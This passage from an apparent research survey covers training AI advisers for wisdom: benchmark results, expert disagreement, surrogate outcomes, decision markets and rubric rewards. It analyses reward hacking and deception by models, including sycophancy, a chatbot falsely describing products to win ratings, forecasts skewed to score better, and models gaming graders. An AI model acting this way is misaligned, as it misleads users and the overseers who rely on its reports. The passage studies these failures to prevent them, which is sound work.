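Other researchers agreed with 77% of these labels. This estimate is rough because most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pairs and checked which was higher. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals. Without the four most frequent proposals, it was about 70%.

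### How models did on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored 52% on average. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%, and the lowest score was 41%. With 92 pairs, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 5 points, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model has better judgement. The evidence for Fable 5 is somewhat stronger, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason.

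Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%. A model guessing at random would score 45% or less about one time in six, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean that a model's taste is the opposite of the experts'.

Some failures occurred because models judged how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told both researchers and models to judge its merits instead. Models tended to do this when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got 31% of those pairs right, compared with 69% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points on average, though there were only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

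The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the models, because the researchers discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving the scores behind the 77%, while the models had no such discussion.

TASTE also tests imitation on a small scale, because its main prompts asked each model to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. Adding examples of the researchers' past scores and comments raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations show that they picked up crude cues, such as a researcher's dislike of synthetic data. Putting a few dozen examples in a prompt is a much weaker method than the training Leong proposes, but it shows that a model can learn what an expert tends to like without learning the reasons behind those preferences.

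### What filtering for agreement discards

The 77% figure comes from unusually clear cases. Each of the 45 questions had three proposals, which form three pairs, and four researchers made about 540 judgements of these pairs in total. Only 19 judgements met the requirements for confidence and a two-point gap. Most of the benchmark consists of pairs of proposals from different questions, of which there were many more to choose from.

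Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) filtered even more material in a similar way for *SoundnessBench*. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. They dropped papers with middling scores and those whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence. After further checks, 1,099 research proposals extracted from the papers remained, about 3% of the original number.

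Filtering makes sense for an evaluation, since nobody can score a model against labels that are mostly noise, but some of what it removes isn't noise. Baig and colleagues used Fable 5 to classify the main reason for each of 129 disagreements in the recorded discussions.

| Main reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
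| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, gaps in knowledge and unclear texts or instructions account for 37% of the disagreements, and a better procedure could remove most of those. Another 44% come from different expectations or priorities. Those are real disagreements between competent people, and clients want a wise adviser for similar decisions, since they rarely pay for advice on easy choices. Filtering out disagreements removes both kinds. A model trained on the remaining pairs would learn to tell strong proposals from weak ones but get no practice at close decisions.

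The confidence filter also concentrates influence. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels in TASTE, and three supplied 79 between them. Four of the ten supplied none, and the filter does not distinguish worse judges from those who are only more modest about their judgement. Confidence is a poor way to choose wise judges, because wisdom includes knowing when a question is too hard to call.

To preserve disagreement between experts, a developer could train a model to predict the spread of their opinions, for example that 60% would fund a project and 40% would not. The developer can score that forecast with a proper scoring rule. The client learns that experts disagree, but not which side is right.

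### Agreement and correctness

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so the researchers could agree and still be wrong. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this by scoring one part of research judgement by results. A model receives a research problem, designs experiments one after another and draws conclusions, while a separate, fixed AI agent writes the code. *TasteVal* measures taste by how little computing the model needs, so a model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing has twice the taste. Across eight tasks, the best of 20 models, Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

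Baig and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, and the tasks differ in many ways, so the two results don't conflict. TasteVal gives the model its problem, while TASTE asks which problems and plans are worth pursuing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Models may really be worse at choosing questions. It is also possible that they only look worse because the mark for a good question is still somebody's opinion. (Some researchers use citation counts instead, which have problems of their own.)

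### What happens when a model optimises ratings

Suppose an expert's rating of an answer is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness. The two are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for persuasiveness. A developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest rating.

The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The ratings have a variance of 5, so their standard deviation is 2.24 and the highest rating is about 5.6 above average. Quality makes up a fifth of the variance, so it contributes a fifth of the gain, or 1.1, and persuasiveness contributes the other 4.5. If the developer could select on quality directly, the gain in quality would be 2.5.

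| Answers to choose from | Gain in rating | Gain in persuasiveness | Gain in quality | Gain in quality when choosing on quality itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Choosing the highest-rated of 100 answers improves quality slightly less than choosing the truly best of five. The ratings are still useful because quality keeps rising, but a developer who looked only at the ratings would think the model had improved five times as much as it had.

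Caveats often make advice better but less convincing, so in real life persuasive answers tend to be worse than others. The example assumes they are no worse, and therefore overstates how much choosing answers by rating improves quality. If quality and persuasiveness have a correlation of −0.5, choosing by rating doesn't improve quality. At −0.6, the best-rated of 100 answers is 0.3 worse than average, even though its rating is 4.0 above average.

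Adding raters reduces only the errors they don't share, and persuasive writing tends to sway all of them. If the variance of 4 came from independent errors, averaging four raters would cut it to 1 and raise the gain in quality from 1.1 to 1.8.

*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) describes the usual precaution, which is to keep the trained model close to a familiar "base policy". In the table, that is like choosing from ten answers instead of a thousand. It limits the damage from misleading ratings, but also the improvement from sound ones.

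### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, as GPT-4o did after an OpenAI update that added users' ratings to its training. Expert raters should reduce it because they have no stake in the user's plan. But experts have their own views, and a model can learn to agree with those instead.

Leong thinks that questions about wisdom are especially likely to reveal what the asker believes. "Would it be reckless to stake the company?" and "Is this the moment to be bold?" concern the same decision, but they suggest that the asker hopes for different answers. A tester can check for sycophancy by asking both and seeing whether the advice changes. Sycophancy is one of the easier faults to measure because this test needs no answer key.

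Developers can also reduce the failures they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced the failures significantly and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

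Advice is harder, because it should depend on some of the client's views. A client who says that they could live happily with bankruptcy has given a good reason to take more risk, while a client who says that the venture can't fail has not. A model trained to ignore both statements would give advice that disregards the client's values. Someone has to decide which statements are values to respect and which are errors to resist, and experts may disagree about this too.

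### AI critics and debate

A rater who has ten minutes per proposal will miss flaws. One remedy is to give the rater an AI critic that points them out, such as a loan that the financing plan counts twice. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Both methods assume that checking a specific objection is easier than judging the whole answer. If that is true, a persuasive but weak answer loses its advantage in a debate, because the opposing system can win by exposing its flaws.

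In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models argued for rival answers to questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. The story determined which answer was right, and the debaters could quote from it. Debaters would have no such text for a question like whether a company should take a risk that could bankrupt it.

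The reasons for disagreement in TASTE suggest how much a critic could help. It could catch misreadings and supply missing references. It could do less about different expectations, which often need an experiment to settle, and little about people weighing novelty and feasibility differently. Leong hopes that using debate well would also make it matter less if the wrong people were chosen to imitate. This seems plausible for mistakes but doubtful for differences in values.

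The critic also has to judge well. Ho and colleagues asked 12 models to judge whether proposals were methodologically sound before seeing any results. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that conference reviewers had rated unsound. The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so Ho and colleagues also had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same information as the models. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

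Stricter instructions mostly replaced wrongful approvals with wrongful rejections. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything not clearly strong, wrongful approvals fell to 20%, but the models recognised only 36% of the sound proposals, down from 92%. GPT-5.4, the best judge under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved. A developer can't tell which instructions suit which critic without testing them on trusted human labels, but the critic was supposed to help produce the labels.

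This starts a regress. If raters reward critics for objections that seem convincing, critics will learn to write convincing objections, and the same arithmetic of quality and persuasiveness applies to them. A second critic could check the first, but someone would have to train that one too. The regress does no harm if each step leaves the person with an easier question, such as whether the plan counts a loan twice, which anyone can check in the accounts. But adding another critic doesn't make it easier to judge whether the company's independence is worth the risk of losing it.

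## Long-run outcomes and early proxies for them

Experts can say within minutes whether they think the client should risk the company, but whether they were right depends on what later happens to it. A developer who wants to use that outcome as ground truth can wait for it, test the model on a past period whose outcomes are already known, or estimate it from early signs.

### Waiting 25 years

Few people have recorded precise long-range forecasts and then checked them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check a precise one may no longer exist. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some forecasts that could be scored. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988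 and 34 people made in 1997.

The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" rows show the score from using the actual frequency of change as the forecast for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

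| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear powers: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear powers: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters. All forecasters' advantage over the base rate shrank from a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25 years.

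So people can forecast some questions with real skill decades ahead, but the evidence is limited. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, suggests that the high scores reflect a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

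The forecasts were also all scored against a single run of history. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for the others, and they scored better because no war occurred. If one had, their Brier score on nuclear war would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others.

Even a perfect 25-year answer key would arrive too late for today's models. A developer who asked the questions now would get the scores in 2051, and even the 5-year forecasts would not resolve until 2031. A later model could use the scores, but it would be learning from decisions people faced a generation earlier.

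### Replaying history

Instead of waiting a generation to score a forecast, researchers can have a model forecast a period that has already passed. An ordinary language model can't forecast the 1930s because its training data covers them, but a model trained only on older text can. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on nothing published after 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a similar model for Polish, lists several others. Ranke-4B comes in versions with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and ChronoGPT has one version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The 1999 version comes close to the model Forethought wished for, one trained on no data from the last thirty years.

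Levine and colleagues measured how much probability talkie gives to short descriptions of historical events. This is the logarithmic score applied to text, which penalizes less expected words more. They report, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, that the penalty rises for events after the model's training cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. Fading foresight would produce roughly this pattern, but new vocabulary would have a similar effect, since a model from 1930 would give little probability to the word "transistor" however well it predicted the course of events.

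Direct questions avoid some of this problem. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. Being wrong about the war is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, because a sensible forecaster in 1930 might also have put the chance of another world war below 50%.

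These models are also hard to turn into advisers. Developers usually use modern writers or AI systems to teach a model to answer questions, and either would bring in later knowledge. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) avoids this by taking the example answers directly from historical documents. It also tests whether the cutoff holds, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its model was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and talkie on 260 billion. Moving the cutoff back allows longer forecasts but leaves the model less to learn from, since little text survives from before 1913.

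We can use history to score predictions but not most advice, because judging advice usually requires knowing what would have happened under a different choice. For example, we know that Britain left the gold standard in 1931, but not what would have followed if it had stayed. France stayed until 1936, which offers a comparison, but it differed from Britain in many other ways.

Long-run results also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A developer can write thousands of questions about the years since 1930, but those years contain fewer than four separate 25-year periods, and a single war or depression affects the answers to most of the questions in its period. A model trained on these questions might learn much more about the twentieth century than about how to forecast 25 years ahead.

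### Predicting the late result from early ones

Companies that run experiments on their customers have a milder version of the same problem, since they want to know the effect of a change over years but have to decide within weeks. A popular solution is the surrogate index, which the economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed. It works in three steps:

1. In old records that contain both early measures S and the late outcome Y, estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early measures and background facts X. Call this μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
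2. Run a new experiment, assign people at random to the change or to a comparison group, and collect the early measures.
3. Give each person the value of μ that matches their early measures, and compare the averages of the two groups.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. Assignment must be as good as random, given the background facts. The early measures must carry the whole effect, so that once an analyst knows them, knowing who received the change doesn't improve the prediction of the late outcome. The relation between the early measures and the late outcome must also be the same in the experiment as in old records.

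Suppose a developer tests an AI adviser on small companies to learn its effect on their ten-year survival. In the old records, 80% of companies that were growing after one year survived, compared with 50% of the others. The adviser raises the share of growing companies from 40% to 60%, but it does this by recommending heavy borrowing, and only 60% of companies that grow through heavy borrowing survive.

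| | With the adviser | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing after one year | 60% | 40% |
| Ten-year survival predicted by the index | 68% | 62% |
| Actual ten-year survival | 56% | 62% |

Based on the index, the adviser appears to raise survival by six points, but the adviser actually lowers it by six. The estimate is wrong because the adviser affected survival through debt as well as through growth. If the developer had included debt among the early measures, and the old records had covered enough heavily indebted companies, the index would have predicted 56% survival.

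Adding more early measures doesn't correct for influences that nobody recorded. If talented owners make their companies both grow and survive, for example, the old records exaggerate how much growth itself helps companies survive. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden causes can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases customers' engagement in the short term but makes them more likely to leave in the long term.

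In commercial experiments, the method has a decent record. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Targeting customers by their revenue over the first one to six months, without an index, did not detectably beat the company's existing approach. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied randomised experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the gain from running more and shorter tests outweighs the loss of reliability.

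Those companies could check the index against real results after a year or two, and their new experiments resembled their old ones. An adviser trained to raise an index would be a harder test of it. Training reinforces whatever raises the early measures, including methods that human managers seldom tried, and each such method makes the old records a less reliable guide to new cases. The developer in the example could add debt to the index, but the model might then learn to recommend cutting maintenance, which could take another ten years to discover.

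### Citations as a proxy for research taste

Many proxies are used without any historical data to support them. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls the simplest kind an "autosurrogate". It uses the short-run effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a constant, to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure.

*TastyBench* uses a similarly direct proxy for research taste, the ability to choose good projects. The proxy is "citation velocity", the rate at which a paper gathers citations. The developers took 200 papers on reinforcement learning and language models from early 2024, kept the 38 that proposed new training methods for reasoning tasks, and ranked them by citations over their first 15 months. They then showed models summaries of two projects at a time, asked which one to pursue, and turned the choices into a ranking.

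Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly, even when told that only citation velocity mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results.

The developers call citation velocity a flawed proxy. It may measure the authors' prestige or computing budget, and the sample contains only published papers with at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise a project that was going to fail. No human took the test. In surrogate index terms, prestige raises citations without raising the value of the research, and nobody has estimated how well 15 months of citations predict that value. The models' low scores are therefore weak evidence about their taste. A high score would also be hard to interpret, and a model trained to get one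 might just learn which topics were fashionable.

### Rating advice in hindsight

A user's rating of advice on the day they receive it is another early proxy. It can mislead because the user has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the adviser's own words influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing raters the consequences before asking for a rating. It uses simulated consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

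Their main test was a chatbot that helps customers choose between three products. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. In training, one language model played the customer, the world and the rater:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. The simulation reveals whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
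3. The rater compares two such episodes and picks the better service.

Liang and colleagues trained the comparison model on ratings given before the second step, then had 200 people each use one of the two models. People rated the service from 1 to 5 immediately after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. "True utility" was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

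| Model trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Share who regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two models received nearly the same immediate ratings, but customers of the first model would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. In one example, the first model falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained in hindsight said that none of them did.

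This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters. It is weaker evidence that simulation can replace a long-run outcome, because the simulated consequence was a fact the researchers had already written down. Nobody knows yet whether the client's venture will succeed, so the simulator would have to forecast it, which is what the client wanted the adviser to do.

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulator needn't encourage deception, because the simulator isn't shown the chatbot's advice and so its predictions can't be influenced by it. That removes the incentive to flatter, but the chatbot can still learn the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator gives ventures like the client's a 60% chance of success when the true chance is 30%, raters will reward the advice to go ahead, and the chatbot will learn to give it sincerely. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that decisions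 with many stages over a long period would need more elaborate simulations.

### Betting on each option

The client could have people who know the industry bet on the company's value in five years, in two markets: one if the client stakes the company and one if it plays safe. Once the client chooses, the market for the rejected option refunds its bets, because that option's outcome will never be observed. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this arrangement, called a decision market, in 1999, and he calls government by such markets "futarchy".

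The refunds let the expert in Chen and colleagues' solar and wind example profit from lying. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, raises a problem that remains even if everyone bets honestly. Market prices reflect what will probably happen *if the client turns out to* choose an option, which may differ from what choosing it would cause. For instance, Tesla's share price might be lower if its board fired Elon Musk, because the firing would reveal that the board's chair had turned against him and might do other things that hurt the company.

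The same problem affects a model that learns from records of past decisions. Suppose staking everything raises any company's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but failing companies are more willing to try it, and the records don't show which companies were failing.

| | Chance of survival if healthy | Chance of survival if failing | Share that were failing | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
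| Staked everything | 70% | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Played safe | 60% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

A model that forecast 30% and 50% would be perfectly calibrated, and no forecast based on these records could be better. But a client who compared the two numbers would wrongly choose to play safe.

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this. Imagine two coins, each with its own market for contracts that pay $1 if the coin lands heads. Only the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and trades on the other are refunded. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and you think heads is 59% likely. You should want the market to flip A, but you may pay more for a contract on B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price and you will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price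 will fall and you will get your money back.

One commenter replied that the refund protects only bids that don't decide the outcome. A trader whose own bid would put B on top can't count on a refund, so the market may still pick the right option even if its prices for unlikely options are wrong. Hanson also disputes the essay's conclusion. Dynomight answers that nobody has stated the assumptions under which such a market gives the right causal answer. That seems to me a fair summary of the debate, though it leaves open how large the distortion is in practice.

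Choosing partly at random, as Chen and colleagues require, solves both problems, because a dice roll doesn't depend on the company's health. Changing the score can't replace this randomness. If two experts disagree only about an option the client will never choose, they expect the same score from any given report, so no score can make each of them strictly prefer to report their own view.

The cost of randomizing depends on the decision. If the client gives the rejected option a 1% chance of being chosen, a developer needs about 30,000 decisions to collect 300 results for rejected options. If the rejected option is worse by £1 million on average, randomizing costs an average of £10,000 per decision. An online shop might accept similar odds when choosing between two page designs, but owners are unlikely to randomize a decision that could ruin their company to improve an adviser's training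 data.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking experts to forecast something observable that is relevant to every option. A firm choosing between solar and wind power could ask about hours of sunshine and average wind speeds, which it can measure whatever it builds. It can then score every forecast and always take the option that looks best. But the firm has to work out for itself how sunshine and wind affect its profits, and weather forecasts don't account for turbine breakdowns.

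### Forecasts that change what they predict

People have years to react to a long-range forecast, and their reactions can change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid-19 forecasting project that avoided this problem by forecasting only a short way ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. Climate scientists can't do that, so they forecast temperatures separately for several air pollution scenarios.

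How much harm a self-affecting forecast does to honesty depends on the strength of its influence. Suppose an AI system publishes a probability q that a town's main employer will close within ten years. Investors read it, and the actual chance becomes

0.3 + a(q − 0.3),

where a is the strength of the forecast's influence. Whatever a is, 30% is an honest forecast, with an expected Brier score of 0.21. If a is 0.1, the forecast with the best expected score is 27.5%, which makes the actual chance 29.75%, so the error is about 2 points. If a is 0.3, the best-scoring forecast is 15%, the actual chance is 25.5%, and the error is more than 10 points.

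Here the dishonest forecast happens to help the town. But if both 0.3s in the formula were 0.7, the honest forecast would be 70%. At the stronger influence, the best-scoring forecast would then be 85%, which would make closure more likely. As in the bank-run example, the score favours the more predictable outcome, whether or not it is better.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence on the outcome, a developer can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as desired. This is impossible with three or more possible outcomes. They also show that some training methods still lead to honest forecasts, because they fit the model to the outcomes that occurred without accounting for its influence on them. In the example with a = 0.3, a developer who began by publishing 50% for many similar towns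 would find that 36% of the employers closed. After retraining, the model would publish 36%, about 32% would close, and the forecasts would eventually settle at 30%. With ten-year questions, however, each round of retraining would take ten years.

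## Criteria for the reasoning process

A developer who can't wait ten years to see how advice turns out could score the reasoning instead. If a client asks an adviser whether to stake the company on a plan, nobody can say today whether the plan will succeed, but any reader can see whether the answer considers what the client could afford to lose. Luck doesn't affect this kind of score, since an adviser who weighs the chance of a flood properly gets credit whether or not the flood comes. Psychologists have scored people's reasoning about hard problems this way for decades.

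### How psychologists score wisdom

The first psychological research programme on wisdom began in the 1980s at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf (2022), in *Looking Beyond Linear*, describe its method. Participants receive a short description of a difficult life problem and think aloud about it. Raters then mark the transcript on five criteria:

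- factual knowledge about the problem
- knowledge of how to deal with it
- acceptance that people have different values and goals
- attention to the history, culture and circumstances behind people's behaviour
- recognition and management of uncertainty

The raters need training. For *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, researchers taught graduate students to apply the Berlin manual and to mark responses individually instead of ranking them. Two students marked each criterion, and each student marked only one, so a good impression on one criterion couldn't raise the marks for the others.

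The psychologist Igor Grossmann, a co-author of *Imagining and building wise machines*, focuses on how people reason rather than what they know. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts* (Brienza and Grossmann, 2017), participants read three real letters to the advice column "Dear Abby" about conflicts between siblings, friends and spouses. An interviewer asks how the story developed and why, how the conflict ended, and what the participant would recommend. Two trained coders then rate the transcript from 1 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot") on qualities such as intellectual humility, attention to other people's perspectives and the search for a compromise. The coders don't know the hypothesis or the participant's age, gender or social class.

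*The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2018) works through a letter from a woman whose husband shows political news clips to visiting friends. A wise answer might begin by admitting that one doesn't know the husband's motives, consider that the habit may pass, and look for an arrangement that suits him and the friends, whereas a merely clever answer might collect evidence against him. The criteria don't favour any particular solution.

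Trained raters agree fairly well. In *Resting state default mode network is associated with wise advising*, two raters scored advice on four dilemmas for humility, flexibility and perspective-taking. The twelve reliability figures ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 and averaged 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures apply to the average of the two raters' scores. By the usual conversion, a single rater's reliability would be about 0.61, which is the more relevant figure for a developer who plans to use one judge.

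These figures aren't directly comparable with those from TASTE, where experienced researchers working alone agreed on the better of two proposals barely more often than chance. But people plausibly find it easier to agree on whether an answer admits its limits than on whether it is good. Their agreement that an answer admits its limits doesn't show whether the answer is good.

Questionnaires are cheaper than interviews. The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale has 21 items about how a person handled a particular conflict. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports that the scale's developers found a correlation of 0.48 between scores taken two years apart. They also found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.39 with other measures of wisdom, so these tests evidently measure rather different things.

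### What the scores predict

Wise reasoning is only weakly related to people's own happiness. In the studies that Glück and colleagues review, life satisfaction correlates at 0.20 with Berlin scores and at 0.17 with scores from Grossmann's method, so the two scores account for about 4% and 3% of the differences in satisfaction between people. People who do well on Grossmann's dilemmas also report somewhat less negative emotion (−0.27) and less brooding (−0.33). Berlin scores are most clearly linked to a sense of personal growth, with correlations of about 0.3 in two of four studies.

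Grossmann and Brienza give a more favourable summary, citing US national data in which a wise outlook predicted rising life satisfaction and positive emotion over 20 years.

Happiness may be the wrong test of wisdom. Some of the Berlin researchers expected wise people to be less cheerful because they think more about the darker sides of life. A developer who wants a good adviser also needs to know how the people who took the advice fared, which the adviser's happiness doesn't measure. *Stronger resting-state neural oscillations associated with wiser advising* cites the closest evidence, a finding that scores for advice predicted clinical psychologists' assessments of its potential to prevent suicide, but both the scores and the assessments are expert judgements.

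The scores also depend heavily on the occasion. Grossmann and Brienza report that one person's wisdom varies over several days at least as much as average wisdom varies between people. The subject matters too. In the "Dear Abby" interviews, participants who hadn't been to college scored almost half a standard deviation higher than the rest, after Brienza and Grossmann controlled for cognitive ability. Education made no significant difference to scores on conflicts between groups in an unfamiliar country. A model that reasons wisely about family quarrels might therefore reason no better than other models about politics.

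Longer answers scored higher in both kinds of interview, by about 0.2 standard deviations for each extra 100 words. People in an interview have little reason to lengthen their answers for a higher score, but training a model on these scores would reward it for doing so.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Johnson and colleagues propose building an AI benchmark from tasks like these. The published dilemmas are probably in models' training data, so testers would write new, more detailed ones. Human raters would score the answers against preset criteria, or other models would if their scores agreed with human scores. The benchmark would also include problems that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

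They suggest two ways to reward metacognition, the management of one's own ways of thinking, during training. A developer could train a model first to recognise which strategy suits a case, such as when to be humble, and then to carry it out. Or the developer could have the model write down both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only when the combination is right. The standard for either could be what a wise person would do, or whether people find the model's explanation acceptable.

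A model in the position of Daphne, the cardiologist who consults a junior colleague, might rely on its own judgement alone and happen to reach the same diagnosis as the colleague. Rewarding the diagnosis would reinforce the model's overconfidence, while rewarding the model for combining its judgement with the colleague's would not.

The stricter reward is also rarer. If a model chooses the right strategy 30% of the time and then carries it out well 40% of the time, only 12% of its answers are rewarded. With eight answers per group, 36% of groups would contain no rewarded answer and so give GRPO no training signal. If the developer first trains the model to choose the right strategy 90% of the time, 36% of answers are rewarded and only 3% of groups contain no rewarded answer. So the two proposals would probably work best together.

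Johnson and colleagues offer no experiments, and they doubt that training will be enough. Language models write one token at a time without explicit planning, so developers may also need to change the models' architecture, for example by adding a separate module that checks the main model's reasoning. A model could also learn to name the strategy that graders prefer and then answer as it would have anyway.

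### Arguments with planted errors

Gabriel Recchia's prize essay for the AI Impacts competition, *Should we just be building more datasets?*, picks out narrower skills that help people avoid large errors. Besides spotting plain mistakes, Recchia wants models to notice three other things:

- Misleading arguments, which may contain no false statement but leave out the facts that count against the conclusion.
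- Accumulated errors, where each step looks reasonable but the conclusion is wrong. If each of 20 steps has an independent 97% chance of being sound, the whole argument has only a 54% chance.
- Side effects. A business plan may involve buying a quantity of some rare mineral, which sounds harmless until someone notices that it is close to the world's supply and that certain cancer treatments depend on it.

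For accumulated errors, Recchia sketches a procedure:

1. Take arguments with correct conclusions, and have a language model insert subtle errors so that they seem to support wrong ones.
2. Keep the arguments that fool the model itself.
3. For each one, find a check that reveals an error even if it doesn't reveal where. Putting a solution back into the original equation is such a check.
4. Train the model on examples of these checks, including sound arguments in which it should find nothing wrong.

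The developer knows which arguments contain a planted error, so this method has ground truth, which most other criteria for reasoning lack. But planted errors may differ from those that people and models make naturally. Recchia also doesn't know how best to build a dataset of side effects. Only two of the existing datasets Recchia lists have marked errors in step-by-step arguments, and they cover mathematics and logic. A model trained on those might still miss errors in philosophy or economics, and Recchia calls for experiments to find out.

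### Rubric rewards

Planted errors teach a model to find faults in other people's reasoning. To reward its own reasoning on a question such as "Should I leave my job to care for a parent?", a developer can use a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish rubrics for the final output from rubrics for the intermediate steps, which can catch a correct answer that rests on faulty logic. The algorithm is much the same for both:

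1. For each question, an expert or a language model writes the criteria and gives each a weight w.
2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. A judge, usually another language model, sets c to 1 for each criterion that an answer meets and 0 for each that it doesn't.
4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, Σwc / Σw.
5. GRPO compares the rewards and makes the better answers more likely.

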